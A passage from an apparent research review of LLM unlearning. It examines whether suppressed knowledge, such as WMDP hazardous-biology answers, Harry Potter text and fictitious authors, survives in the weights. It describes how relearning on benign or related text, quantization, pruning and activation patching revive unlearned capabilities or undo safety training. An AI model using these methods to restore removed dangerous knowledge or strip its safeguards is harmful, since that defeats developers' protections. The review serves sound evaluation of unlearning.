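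A toy model from Rosati and colleagues shows how the held-out test could mislead when applied to a skill. The input X is either 1 or −1, the correct answer Y equals X, and the model outputs a·X. With a = 0, the model always outputs zero, and neither its output nor its one weight contains any information about the answer. The squared-error loss is ½(aX − Y)², which equals ½(a − 1)² for both inputs. Its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one gradient step on either input with learning rate 1 sets a to 1, and the model is then right on both.

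If we train this model only on X = 1 and hold out X = −1, it answers the held-out input correctly after one step, even though it had retained nothing about the rule. It would have learned the rule Y = −X just as fast, because the only missing information was the sign, which one example supplies. An arbitrary list of birthdays has no such rule, so learning one birthday doesn't help the model predict the others.

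Roger argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that abilities differ less from facts than they seem to. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing recursive functions requires knowing certain patterns, which a developer could remove in the same way as facts. He makes two exceptions. One is the use of permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose, such as using skills from a cybersecurity competition in a real attack. The other is the ability to rediscover missing information or learn it from the prompt, which he expects to grow as models become more capable. Reconstruction during relearning depends on much the same ability, so more capable models should be better at it too.

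### How much of a revived skill is rebuilt

To measure reconstruction of a skill, researchers need a model that has the related knowledge but never learned the skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, produced such models by having them read complete chess games but leaving moves made in check, which happens on about 7% of boards, out of the training loss. The rest of the games could still teach the models how the pieces move and which squares are under attack.

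Marosi and Antal then restored the missing signal and counted the tokens the models needed to place 60% of their probability on legal moves when in check. The models that had trained furthest needed less than 1% of the tokens that a model of the same size needed from random weights, or 3.1% to 7.5% including a short warm-up phase. These models had never been trained on this skill, although learning it this fast could look like evidence that it had been suppressed.

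The saving was specific to chess. Marosi and Antal also taught the models a scrambled rule, in which a fixed permutation replaced each correct move with another. Models starting from random weights needed almost the same number of tokens to learn the true and scrambled rules. Models with chess knowledge needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule, so their advantage came from that knowledge and not just from a general readiness to learn. Part of this advantage came from closely related positions. When Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal on boards where a careless move would expose the king, the estimated contribution of the remaining data to the skill fell by 63%, compared with 33% and 19% when they withheld it on random sets of positions.

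They also compared these models, which had never been trained on the skill, with models that had learned it and then lost it. They removed the skill by continuing training without the signal for a shorter or longer time, by gradient ascent, or by pushing activations in a random direction, as RMU does. When both kinds of model started from the same probability on legal moves, the never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill. Adjacent knowledge therefore explains much of why relearning is faster than training from random weights, but it does not explain this 5- to 20-fold difference.

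The clearest evidence that the old skill survived gradient ascent comes from resuming training without any signal from positions in check. On a scale from 0 to 1 that compares the probability of legal escapes with that of moves leaving the king in danger, the scores of models that had undergone gradient ascent rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 within 12 steps, while those of the never-trained models changed by less than 0.03. The relearning data cannot have taught the skill, and the never-trained models' results show that ordinary chess data could not rebuild it in that time.

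The size of the lead varied with the skill. In models that write molecules as strings of characters, the never-trained models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn to close rings. For subject-verb agreement in English text, they needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, although the removal methods had left more of that skill than the never-trained models had. Chess models that had kept 3% of the training signal for positions in check needed a quarter as much further training as models that had kept none. A leaky filter can give a control the same kind of head start.

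Marosi and Antal's results also weaken the argument that a small change to the weights can only uncover an existing skill, because they show that it can also assemble one from parts that were already there. They restored the signal to never-trained chess models but allowed training to change only one of the upper blocks or a low-rank correction. The models still acquired the skill, using 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as when all the weights could change. In one model, the change that completed the skill was 1.5% of the size of the weights. Adding it to later versions of the same model, without further training, gave them the skill too.

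The same approach works less cleanly on a larger model. Marosi and Antal trained a seven-billion-weight language model on text containing only 3% of the usual amount of the programming language Rust. It predicted terms in Rust code with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text. After further training on unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. This recovery was much less dramatic than it looks, because the filtered model had already read about 259,000 tokens of Rust. Counting those, it needed 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model.

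If adjacent text teaches part of a filtered subject, preventing that learning should make the subject harder to learn later. *DETER* (2026) tested this by suppressing what models learned about a target domain during pretraining, in addition to filtering out documents. To match the loss of an unfiltered model, the suppressed models needed more than twice as many tokens of PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, as models with filtering alone. This fits the view that the filtered models had learned useful biology from the rest of the data. However, active suppression might also slow later learning regardless of what the model knows.

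A held-out test may work for some skills after all. A player can block a check from a rook, bishop or queen, but not from a knight. Marosi and Antal took a small model trained only on games without any check and showed it 3,072 replies to knight checks. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 on new knight checks, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where the only legal reply was to block. Training on blocks raised that figure to 0.89, so the model could learn to block but did not infer it from replies to knight checks. If a model that once knew both skills recovered blocking after relearning only replies to knight checks, reconstruction would be an unlikely explanation. Each condition was a single run, and the test requires knowing in advance which parts of a skill a model does not pick up by learning the others.

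## Which retraining data bring a capability back

Researchers can also keep the test questions fixed and vary how closely the relearning text relates to the subject, to see when relearning fails. If text that holds no information about a capability brings it back, the model must have kept some of that capability. If only text on the same subject works, that text may have weakened a suppressor, or it may have given the model enough background to work out the missing facts.

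| Relearning data | Intact mechanism and suppressor | Deletion, then reconstruction | Deletion, then ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forgotten examples | Capability returns | Returns | Returns |
| Same topic, without the answers | Returns if the suppressor covers the topic | Returns where the model can infer the answers | Does not return |
| Same sentence form, other topic | Returns if the suppressor acts on the form | Does not return | Does not return |
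| Unrelated text | Returns if almost any training disturbs the suppressor | Does not return | Does not return |

A residual trace should respond to retraining like an intact mechanism, but recover less. The last two rows of the third column have an exception. If suppression also damaged the model's general command of language, unrelated text can repair that damage, and the model may then infer answers from adjacent knowledge it never lost. In every row, a failure to revive the capability is weak evidence, because the retraining text may not have changed the suppressor.

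### Background text on the same subject

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to memorise eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, then suppressed them with several unlearning methods. They next trained the suppressed models on general facts about the three main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the memorised text. This brought the models' output much closer to the original wording, especially when the suppression method was gradient ascent, and the models sometimes completed a sentence word for word. The same training did not help a model that had not memorised the paragraphs, whose overlap with the original wording was 0.145 before and 0.141 after. Nobody could infer a novel's exact wording from a description of its characters, so the passages must have survived in the weights.

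They got a similar result with TOFU's fictitious authors. After unlearning, they retrained a model on questions about one book by each author and asked it for the authors' other titles. It succeeded for 40% of the authors after 30 steps, but for only 20% after 60, when it had begun to produce variations on the titles in the retraining data. A model that had never seen the rest of the biographies never produced any of the other titles.

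Their test on dangerous knowledge is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions, had GPT-4 write general background on the subjects mentioned in them, and filtered out any answers. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods, applied through LoRA, lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2. The test had no control model that lacked the knowledge, so the relearned models may have reconstructed answers from the background text. The scores also depend on fluency. One suppressed model answered a question about attacking a smart home with an endlessly repeated fragment and scored 1. After relearning, it wrote a generic essay on smart home security and scored 6, one point below the original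 model.

They also tested four-option questions after gradient ascent, and varied the relearning text:

| Relearning text | Accuracy on WMDP |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Relevant background in German | 43.8% |
| Relevant background in English | 47.8% |

Retraining on gibberish did not bring the capability back, since the model scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing. German text worked nearly as well as English, so the retraining text did not need to share the wording of the questions. But only text on the topic worked, so the result is consistent both with retraining removing a suppressor and with retraining rebuilding the capability.

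### Ordinary web pages

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) suppressed knowledge in two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and then retrained them on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. They suppressed the knowledge with RMU and with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Its fourth column counts only the questions to which the suppressed model gave any answer.

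| Model and method | Original | Suppressed | Suppressed, when it answered | After relearning on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 68.9% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 39.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 59.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% | 72.0% |

These figures were measured after 1,000 steps of relearning, but 100 steps were enough for complete recovery in most cases. The web pages must have included some biology, but the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues learned slowly even from hundreds of millions of tokens on biological threats. It is therefore very unlikely that 100 steps on general text taught the models measured here the subject.

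The LLMU results are weak evidence about hidden knowledge. These models had mostly stopped answering, and when they did answer they were right nearly as often as the original model. LLMU had also badly damaged their language ability. Zephyr's perplexity on web text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 7.9 to about 30,000, and training on web text would repair that damage.

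RMU is the more informative case. It raised Zephyr's perplexity only to 8.5 and left the Llama model's answers little better than guesses, yet retraining on web pages restored both models almost completely. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning teaches a model a filter that stops it from answering harmful questions. Their tests without retraining support this, since translating the questions into Hindi raised the accuracy of the LLMU-suppressed Llama model from 3.0% to 37.4%.

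Web pages worked here and gibberish failed for Hu and colleagues, though neither is about biology, because a model that responds to biology questions with nonsense has partly stopped writing normal text. Web pages train it to write normally again, while gibberish does not. The length of training may also have mattered, since Hu and colleagues made only one or two passes through a small set of text.

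### Topic against sentence form

Some of the same researchers then compared retraining texts of different relevance in the BLUR benchmark (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025). They retrained models that had unlearned something on closely related text, loosely related text, or 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the closely related text was about Harry himself and the loosely related text was about wizards and magic. For a model that had unlearned facts about 200 famous people (a benchmark called RWKU), the closely related text was about films and celebrities and the loosely related text was about car brands.

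The researchers measured recovery with ROUGE-L, the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the new answer. These are their results after gradient ascent:

| Suppressed knowledge | Before relearning | Closely related | Loosely related | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| WMDP | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| Famous people | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

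Hu and colleagues conclude from BLUR that relearning works better when the retraining text is more relevant. The pattern is clear for the first two subjects. For famous people, text about car brands worked almost as well as text about celebrities, but it worked better than celebrity text after negative preference optimization (NPO), a milder relative of gradient ascent. Lorem Ipsum made those models' scores worse.

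*Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes BLUR's ordering to the amount of training. BLUR makes one pass through each text, so longer texts get more gradient steps. The researchers reran the comparison with the same number of steps for every text and kept each text's best score during training. Most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared, and for Harry Potter even Lorem Ipsum did about as well. Equal steps make the comparison fairer, but taking the best of several fluctuating scores tends to overstate the result for every text, and some runs lasted only four steps.

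They propose that sentence form matters more than topic. To test this, they took a Llama 2 chat model that had learned all of TOFU and made it unlearn ten of its 200 authors. The test questions gave details such as an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. The topical relearning set contained the other questions about the same ten authors. The same-form set asked for the full names of different authors in the same way. Retraining on the topical set recovered none of the names after 11, 23, 35 or 47 steps, while retraining on the same-form set recovered 20%, 80%, 70% and 70%. A model trained without the ten authors recovered no names with either set. The names are arbitrary, so the suppressed model must have kept them.

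The topic of the retraining data may still matter. The topical questions contain the missing names, for example when they ask where a named author was born, but they train the model to go from the name to the birthplace. The test requires going from the birthplace to the name, and language models trained in one direction often fail to learn the other. More natural text on the topic might have worked better.

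The same-form questions also came from the retain set, so the model had known their answers before unlearning. Unlearning badly damaged that knowledge, leaving the suppressed model with a ROUGE-L score of only 0.10 on the retain set. A single change had evidently suppressed answers about all the authors, and retraining on some of them would weaken that suppression for the rest. Deeb and Roger's held-out tests also used a single question format, so shared form may account for part of the recovery they saw between unrelated subjects.

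### How far the datasets explain the disagreement

The two studies varied different things. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* measures the similarity of two sentences by the smallest number of character edits that turns one into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

In TOFU, the same-form questions have an average similarity of 0.451 to the test questions, and the topical questions average 0.235. BLUR's relearning texts, including Lorem Ipsum, all fall between 0.177 and 0.225. BLUR changed the topic, but the form of its texts stayed about equally dissimilar to the test questions, so it could not have detected a large effect of form. Hu and colleagues left TOFU out of BLUR's relearning test because they found relevance hard to grade for invented facts.

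*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also attributes BLUR's results largely to differences in form, which is hard to accept because the differences are so small. Lorem Ipsum scores 0.182 against the Harry Potter material, slightly more than passages about wizards do. At that level, the measure probably reflects little more than chance overlap between letters. The German background text also revived almost as much as the English did, which is evidence against form as a general explanation.

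The studies also disagree about the same relearning text, so the datasets can't explain everything. In BLUR, the passages about Harry Potter raised a suppressed model's score from 0.291 to 0.491 on 200 questions. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, they had little effect on ten trivia questions, although they directly answer five of them. Trivia in the same form about other fictional worlds, such as a question about Frodo Baggins's birthday, raised the scores to the original level and sometimes above it. In this study, GPT-4o graded the answers, which is a different measure from word overlap. Scores above the original model's also suggest that the trivia taught the model to answer better, which would raise its grade without recovering a fact.

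The researchers also tried to separate form from topic on WMDP's biology texts. They took sentences from a suppressed review of two enzymes and replaced the key terms with nonsense. About 24 steps of retraining on this text almost fully restored the model's performance on five questions about the review. Retraining on questions in the same form as the test questions, but with nonsense content, restored much less of it. This suggests that resemblance to the forgotten text matters, not resemblance to the test. But the altered sentences still name one enzyme and include phrases about where the body produces it, so they share the review's topic as well as its form.

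The form of the retraining data therefore seems to matter most when the forgotten material is repetitive, as it is in TOFU. For ordinary prose, the evidence favors topic over form, though the comparison at equal numbers of steps leaves topic's advantage in doubt.

Form and topic may both work by the same route. One gradient step on the relearning data changes the loss on the forgotten data by approximately

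ΔL_forgotten ≈ −η · (g_forgotten · g_relearning)

where η is the learning rate and each g is the gradient of the loss on that data. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on one set lowers the loss on the other. In TOFU, the same-form questions had much more closely aligned gradients with the test questions than the topical ones did, and produced more similar activations. Text on the same topic could align the gradients elsewhere. Alignment explains why relearning works with some data and not with others, but a lower loss brings back a missing name only if the model still has it, so the model trained without the ten authors remains the essential evidence.

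### Suppression of the answer's opening

Revival by form suggests that unlearning had acted on the form of the answer. Most TOFU answers to name questions start with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. The probability that a model gives such an answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(opening | question) × P(name | question, opening)

Suppose the original model uses the opening with probability 0.9 and then gives the right name with probability 0.9, so it gives the answer 81% of the time. If unlearning reduces the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the model almost never gives the answer. Relearning on other authors' names teaches the model to use the opening again, and once that probability is back to 0.9, the model gives the missing name 81% of the time again.

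*Rethinking Benign Relearning* provides two kinds of evidence for this account. First, the ratio of the average loss on the words of the opening to the average loss on the name rose throughout unlearning, so the model was losing the opening faster than the name. Second, when the researchers supplied the opening, the suppressed model continued with the right name about 90% of the time, however long unlearning had run. Because this second test needs no further training, it is better evidence than relearning that the names had survived.

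Hu and colleagues had found the same effect in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then used gradient ascent until it never produced the pair. Next, they retrained it on the same lists, cut off after "Anthony". The model's loss on "Mark" fell along with its loss on "Anthony", although "Mark" never appeared in the retraining data. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, but never if it had occurred once.

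Training a model to refuse also seems to suppress mainly the start of its answers. When the researchers trained TOFU models to reply "I don't know" to questions about the ten authors, the names disappeared sooner than with gradient ascent, but nearly all of them came back within a few steps of relearning on questions of the same form.

This account probably does not extend to WMDP. The scientific articles in its forget set have no common opening, and retraining on general web pages restored the capability in Doshi and Stickland's models without any examples of a particular answer format. If these models had a suppressor, it must have been broader than a template.

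### Paraphrasing the questions before unlearning

If unlearning acts on the template because the forget set repeats it, more varied questions should make it act on the names. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the ten name questions in many different forms without changing the answers. The average similarity between the forget questions and the same-form relearning questions fell from 0.451 to 0.224. Unlearning on the rewritten questions took fewer steps and did less harm, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.41 on the retain set, compared with 0.10 for the original questions.

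With this change, relearning on the original same-form questions brought back no names after enough unlearning, about 50 steps. The losses on the opening and on the name rose about equally. When given the opening, the model gave the right name 30% of the time after 25 steps of unlearning and never after that. The answers still shared a template, so the template had protected the names only in combination with uniform questions.

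These results show that unlearning now affected the names themselves, but it may have hidden them more thoroughly without deleting them. The relearning questions now resembled the forget set no more than the topical questions had. The topical questions had failed from the start, so if relearning depends on similarity of form, the relearning questions should fail here too. A fairer test would use relearning questions that ask for other authors' names in the same variety of forms used during unlearning. Another would retrain the model on five of the ten forgotten names and test it on the other five.

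## Locating the components that suppress a capability

In the TOFU experiments, unlearning mainly affected the stock opening of each answer. This shows which words the model stopped writing, but not which part of the network changed. If researchers knew which part changed, they could check whether relearning reverses that change or restores the capability in some other way.

### Four ways to search

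One way to locate the components that suppress a capability is to copy each layer of the original model into the suppressed model separately, testing the capability each time. If a single original layer revives the capability, the suppression depended on the change to that layer. If many layers must be restored together, either the suppressor is spread across them or several suppressors each block the capability on their own. The experimenter looks for the smallest number of layers that is enough, since restoring every layer recreates the original model.

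If copying a layer's original weights into the fine-tuned model revives a capability, the result is ambiguous. The copy removes whatever fine-tuning added to the layer and restores whatever it deleted, so it would revive a fact whether fine-tuning had added a suppressor to that layer or erased the fact from it.

Activation patching changes no weights. The experimenter runs the original and suppressed models on the same question, replacing the suppressed model's activations at a chosen point with the original model's. If the suppressed model then answers correctly, its later layers can still turn those activations into the answer. But the activations may already contain the answer. After the last layer, they almost determine the next word, so patching them in would produce the right answer even in a model that never learned the fact. A good control is to apply the same patch to a model built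 from the same base but never trained on the fact.

Pruning adds nothing from the original model, so when letter counting returned after Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, this was strong evidence that those neurons had been suppressing it. Pruning can miss suppression if fine-tuning slightly changed many weights that the capability's own mechanism also uses, because there are then no separate neurons to delete.

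The experimenter can also compare the weight changes made by suppression (u_s) and by relearning (u_r):

u_s = θ_suppressed − θ_original

u_r = θ_relearned − θ_suppressed

cos(u_s, u_r) = (u_s · u_r) / (‖u_s‖ ‖u_r‖)

The share of each update that falls in each layer shows whether suppression and relearning changed the same layers. The cosine between the two updates within a layer shows whether relearning moved the weights back (near −1), further in the same direction (near 1) or in an unrelated direction (near 0). Two random changes to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix typically have a cosine within about 0.0005 of zero, so a cosine of −0.05 is far outside what chance would produce. But if the two updates are equally long, that cosine means relearning undid only 5% of the suppression update. Noise in training pulls the cosine towards zero, so a small negative cosine is also compatible with a full reversal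 of the few changes that mattered.

Even a strongly negative cosine can result from either suppression or deletion. In the earlier example of a model that outputs (a + b)·x, relearning adds 0.5 to both weights whether fine-tuning suppressed the output (b goes from 0 to −1) or deleted the mechanism (a goes from 1 to 0), so the cosine is −0.71 in both cases. Pruning can distinguish them, because setting b to zero restores the capability in the first case, but removing weights can't restore it in the second.

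| Test | Result that points to a suppressor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restore original weights layer by layer | One or a few layers revive the capability | Whether those layers held a suppressor or had lost the mechanism |
| Patch original activations into the suppressed model | The patch revives the capability, but not in a never-trained model | Whether the responsible weights lie at the patched point or earlier |
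| Prune the suppressed model | Deleting a few neurons revives the capability | If nothing returns, whether the suppressor shares weights with the mechanism |
| Compare the two updates | Relearning changes the same layers in the opposite direction | Whether relearning removed a suppressor or rebuilt a mechanism |

A patch that revives a capability shows one way to restore it, but relearning follows the gradient of its own training data and may restore it another way. In the example, pruning removes the whole suppressor, but relearning removes only half of it. If we set b back to −1 after relearning, the model still outputs 0.5·x.

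The same intervention would work as a test on real networks. The experimenter puts the suppressed version of the located component back into the relearned model and checks whether the capability disappears again. Another test is to freeze the component during relearning. If the capability returns just as fast, relearning doesn't need to reverse the change fine-tuning made to that component.

### Value vectors and coefficients

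Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron) as well as attention heads. The MLP's output is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The value vectors vᵢ are weights that stay the same for every input, and interpretability researchers often treat them as the place where a model stores facts. The coefficient mᵢ depends on the input because it measures how well the incoming activation x matches the key vector kᵢ, another set of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Unlearning could therefore hide a fact by changing the value vectors, the coefficients that scale them, or how the attention heads pass information along.

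Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested these possibilities on the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 and on OLMo-7B. They made each model unlearn ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games, using 6,000 passages from pretraining text for each concept. The two unlearning methods were gradient difference and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other while staying close to its original outputs.

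They then restored one kind of component at a time, in windows of five consecutive layers, and scored the result:

KRS = 1 − (distance of the restored model's outputs from the original's) / (distance of the suppressed model's outputs from the original's)

A Knowledge Recovery Score of 1 means the outputs match the original model's, and 0 means the restoration brought them no closer. The score is based on the mean squared difference between the models' logits for the next 30 tokens. Because restoring attention in one layer also changes the coefficients in later layers, Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with the other components held fixed.

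| Component restored | Score when other components can respond | Score when other components stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs in deeper layers | Above 0.3 | Up to about 0.08 (Llama 2) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak | Not applicable |

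Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the knowledge in the value vectors and changed how the model retrieves it. The near-zero score for restoring the value vectors is weak evidence on its own, because even if they had changed, restoring them might not help while the altered coefficients still blocked the output. The score of 0.8 for restoring the coefficients is better evidence, because it means that the suppressed model's own value vectors in the last layers nearly reproduce the original output when scaled by the original coefficients.

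However, the value vectors in earlier layers remain untested. Research that Hong and colleagues cite places factual recall in the middle layers. The patched coefficients came from an original model whose middle layers were intact, so they may include the result of that recall. Applying the same patch to a model that never learned about Harry Potter would show how much of the score comes from the patch itself.

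The coefficients are also activations, so they show where the suppression takes effect, which may not be where the weights changed. A coefficient in the last layer could change because its key vector changed or because of many small weight changes in earlier layers.

Hong and colleagues also found signs that the change was not specific to the forgotten concepts. As unlearning went on, the model's answers to unrelated questions drifted from the original model's, as did its answers about the target concepts. A general change to retrieval would cause this drift, and it would also make it easy for relearning on one subject to revive another.

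### Toxicity after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced a suppressed behaviour further back through the network. They studied the tendency of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, to continue certain prompts with insults and swear words. They trained a linear probe on about half a million labelled comments, and it distinguished toxic from harmless text with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Several of these vectors directly raise the probability of abusive words, and subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

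Training with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, with every matrix keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original version. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their coefficients had dropped because the incoming activations no longer matched their key vectors as well.

The shift in those activations came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors belong to neurons that are inactive on the relevant prompts. In GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative coefficient instead of zero, so a small change to its value vector reaches the residual stream with its sign reversed. As an invented example, if 50,000 inactive neurons each have a coefficient of −0.1 and training moves each value vector by −0.001 along some direction, each neuron adds 0.0001 in that direction,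 and together they add 5. Changes this small can therefore combine to steer activations away from the toxic neurons.

To confirm that the toxic vectors still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven of them by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and the model's general language ability stayed the same. This is good evidence that a few components can revive the behaviour without training. However, the scaling amplified the seven neurons strongly enough to overcome the change DPO had made, without reversing it. Relearning might do the same, or it might reverse the change, and this experiment doesn't show which.

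*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with the earlier study, disputes how much of DPO's effect acts through the toxic neurons. It patched in the opposite direction, setting the average coefficients of the 256 most toxic neurons in a model before DPO to their values after DPO, and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

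| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Before DPO, with toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect was spread across the MLP layers. Just over half of all neurons changed in ways that reduced toxicity, and the rest changed in ways that increased it, so the net reduction was modest. When Yang and colleagues patched the groups of neurons that reduced toxicity, they reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeded it in the other two models. The excess is unsurprising, since the patch leaves out the neurons that increased toxicity.

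The two studies are compatible here because amplifying seven neurons can make a model toxic even if suppressing those neurons was only a small part of how fine-tuning reduced its toxicity. In this case, the patch that restores the behaviour does not identify the change that suppressed it.

Lee, Bai and colleagues contrast their result with the localised wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. They suggest that DPO spreads its changes out because, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it penalises departures from the original model's outputs. Neither study tests this by removing the penalty.

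### Patching the suppressed model into the original

Patching suppressed activations into the original model avoids giving the suppressed model the answer. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned this into a score, using TOFU's fictitious authors and a small Llama model with about one billion weights. They insert activations from a control trained without the forgotten authors into the original model, one layer at a time, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Then they repeat this with activations from the suppressed model. For each layer,

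share erased = fall with the suppressed model's activations / fall with the control's activations

limited to the range from 0 to 1. They average the shares over the layers where the control's activations cause a noticeable fall, weighting each layer by the size of that fall. A score of 0 means that the original model's later layers can still read the fact from the suppressed model's activations. A score of 1 means that the suppressed model's activations are as little help as the control's.

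One model had learned through DPO to answer "I don't know". For a question whose answer is "historical fiction", the control's activations at layer 13 lowered the log-probability of that answer by 1.299. The suppressed model's activations lowered it by 0.299, which is 23% as much, so the share erased at that layer was 23%. The overall erasure score for the question was 0.21, compared with 0.80 from a simpler method that converts each layer's activations directly into word predictions. The fact was still in the activations, but in a form that the simpler method could not detect.

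The depth varied greatly between methods. For the version of each method that did best on the standard tests, the average score was 0.25 for plain training on "I don't know", 0.52 for gradient difference, 0.62 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. All four were below 0.77, the score that best separated models trained on the authors from models that were not, so by that standard they all left recoverable information. The depth varied just as much within one model. After training on "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, while names, book titles and biographical details scored below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no answer but has no such relation to a book title, so for titles the training changes only the final output.

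These scores locate the suppressor by elimination. If the activations at layer 13 still encode the fact, whatever prevents the model from stating it must act after that layer. However, the facts were taught by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning may remove such facts more thoroughly than facts learned in pretraining.

### Revival by rounding and pruning

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. A simple version divides the range of the weights into equal steps and rounds each weight w to the nearest one:

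Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step Δ is 0.1 at four bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.313. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At eight bits the step is 0.00625 and the two values round differently, so the change survives.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, quantized models that had been trained to unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter novels from the MUSE benchmark. When the unlearning method also trained on a retain set, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. With one variant of gradient ascent, the figures for the novels were 13% and 89%.

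Rounding involves no training, so it cannot teach a model the novels or let it rebuild them from related knowledge. Recovery after rounding is therefore better evidence than recovery after relearning that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. A model that never read the novels would get some questions right, so not all of the 83% comes from remembering them, but the rise from 21% must come from something that unlearning had hidden.

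Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of suppressed capabilities after rounding to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining Llama 3 8B, and training on the retain set further discourages large changes. Many weights therefore round to the same value in the suppressed and original models. Weights close to a rounding threshold may not. If weights are spread evenly between thresholds, a change of 0.007 with a rounding step of 0.1 moves 7% of them across a threshold, and their rounded values then differ from the originals by a full step. Rounding can therefore show that a suppressor consists of small changes, but not which layers contain them.

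In a further test on MUSE, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found the same effect for only some methods. After four-bit rounding, all four measures of retained content rose by 3 to 71 points for models unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, and by 0.4 to 49 points for models unlearned with NPO and a constraint on retained text. All four stayed at zero for plain gradient ascent, but this is weak evidence of deep forgetting. Zhang and colleagues note that gradient ascent without a constraint destroys nearly all of a model's general usefulness, and a model damaged that badly has little ability left to recover.

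RMU's scores, by contrast, fell by 3 to 11 points after rounding. RMU had suppressed the content only partly, with scores between 11 and 48 before rounding, and rounding can make any model write worse. RMU's changes could have been too large to round away, but the lower scores don't show that RMU deleted more than the other methods.

Pruning can also undo safety training in a language model. Wei and colleagues (2024), cited by Yang and colleagues, did this by removing 3% of the weights, chosen for their importance to safety. In a model with seven billion weights, that is 210 million weights, far more than the dozen neurons that were enough in the letter counters.

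### Internal change and recovery in TRIAGE

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested whether the size of the internal change predicts how much a model regains. For each weight, they average the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. They then calculate the relative change from the original to the suppressed model:

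shift = ‖F_original − F_suppressed‖ / ‖F_original‖

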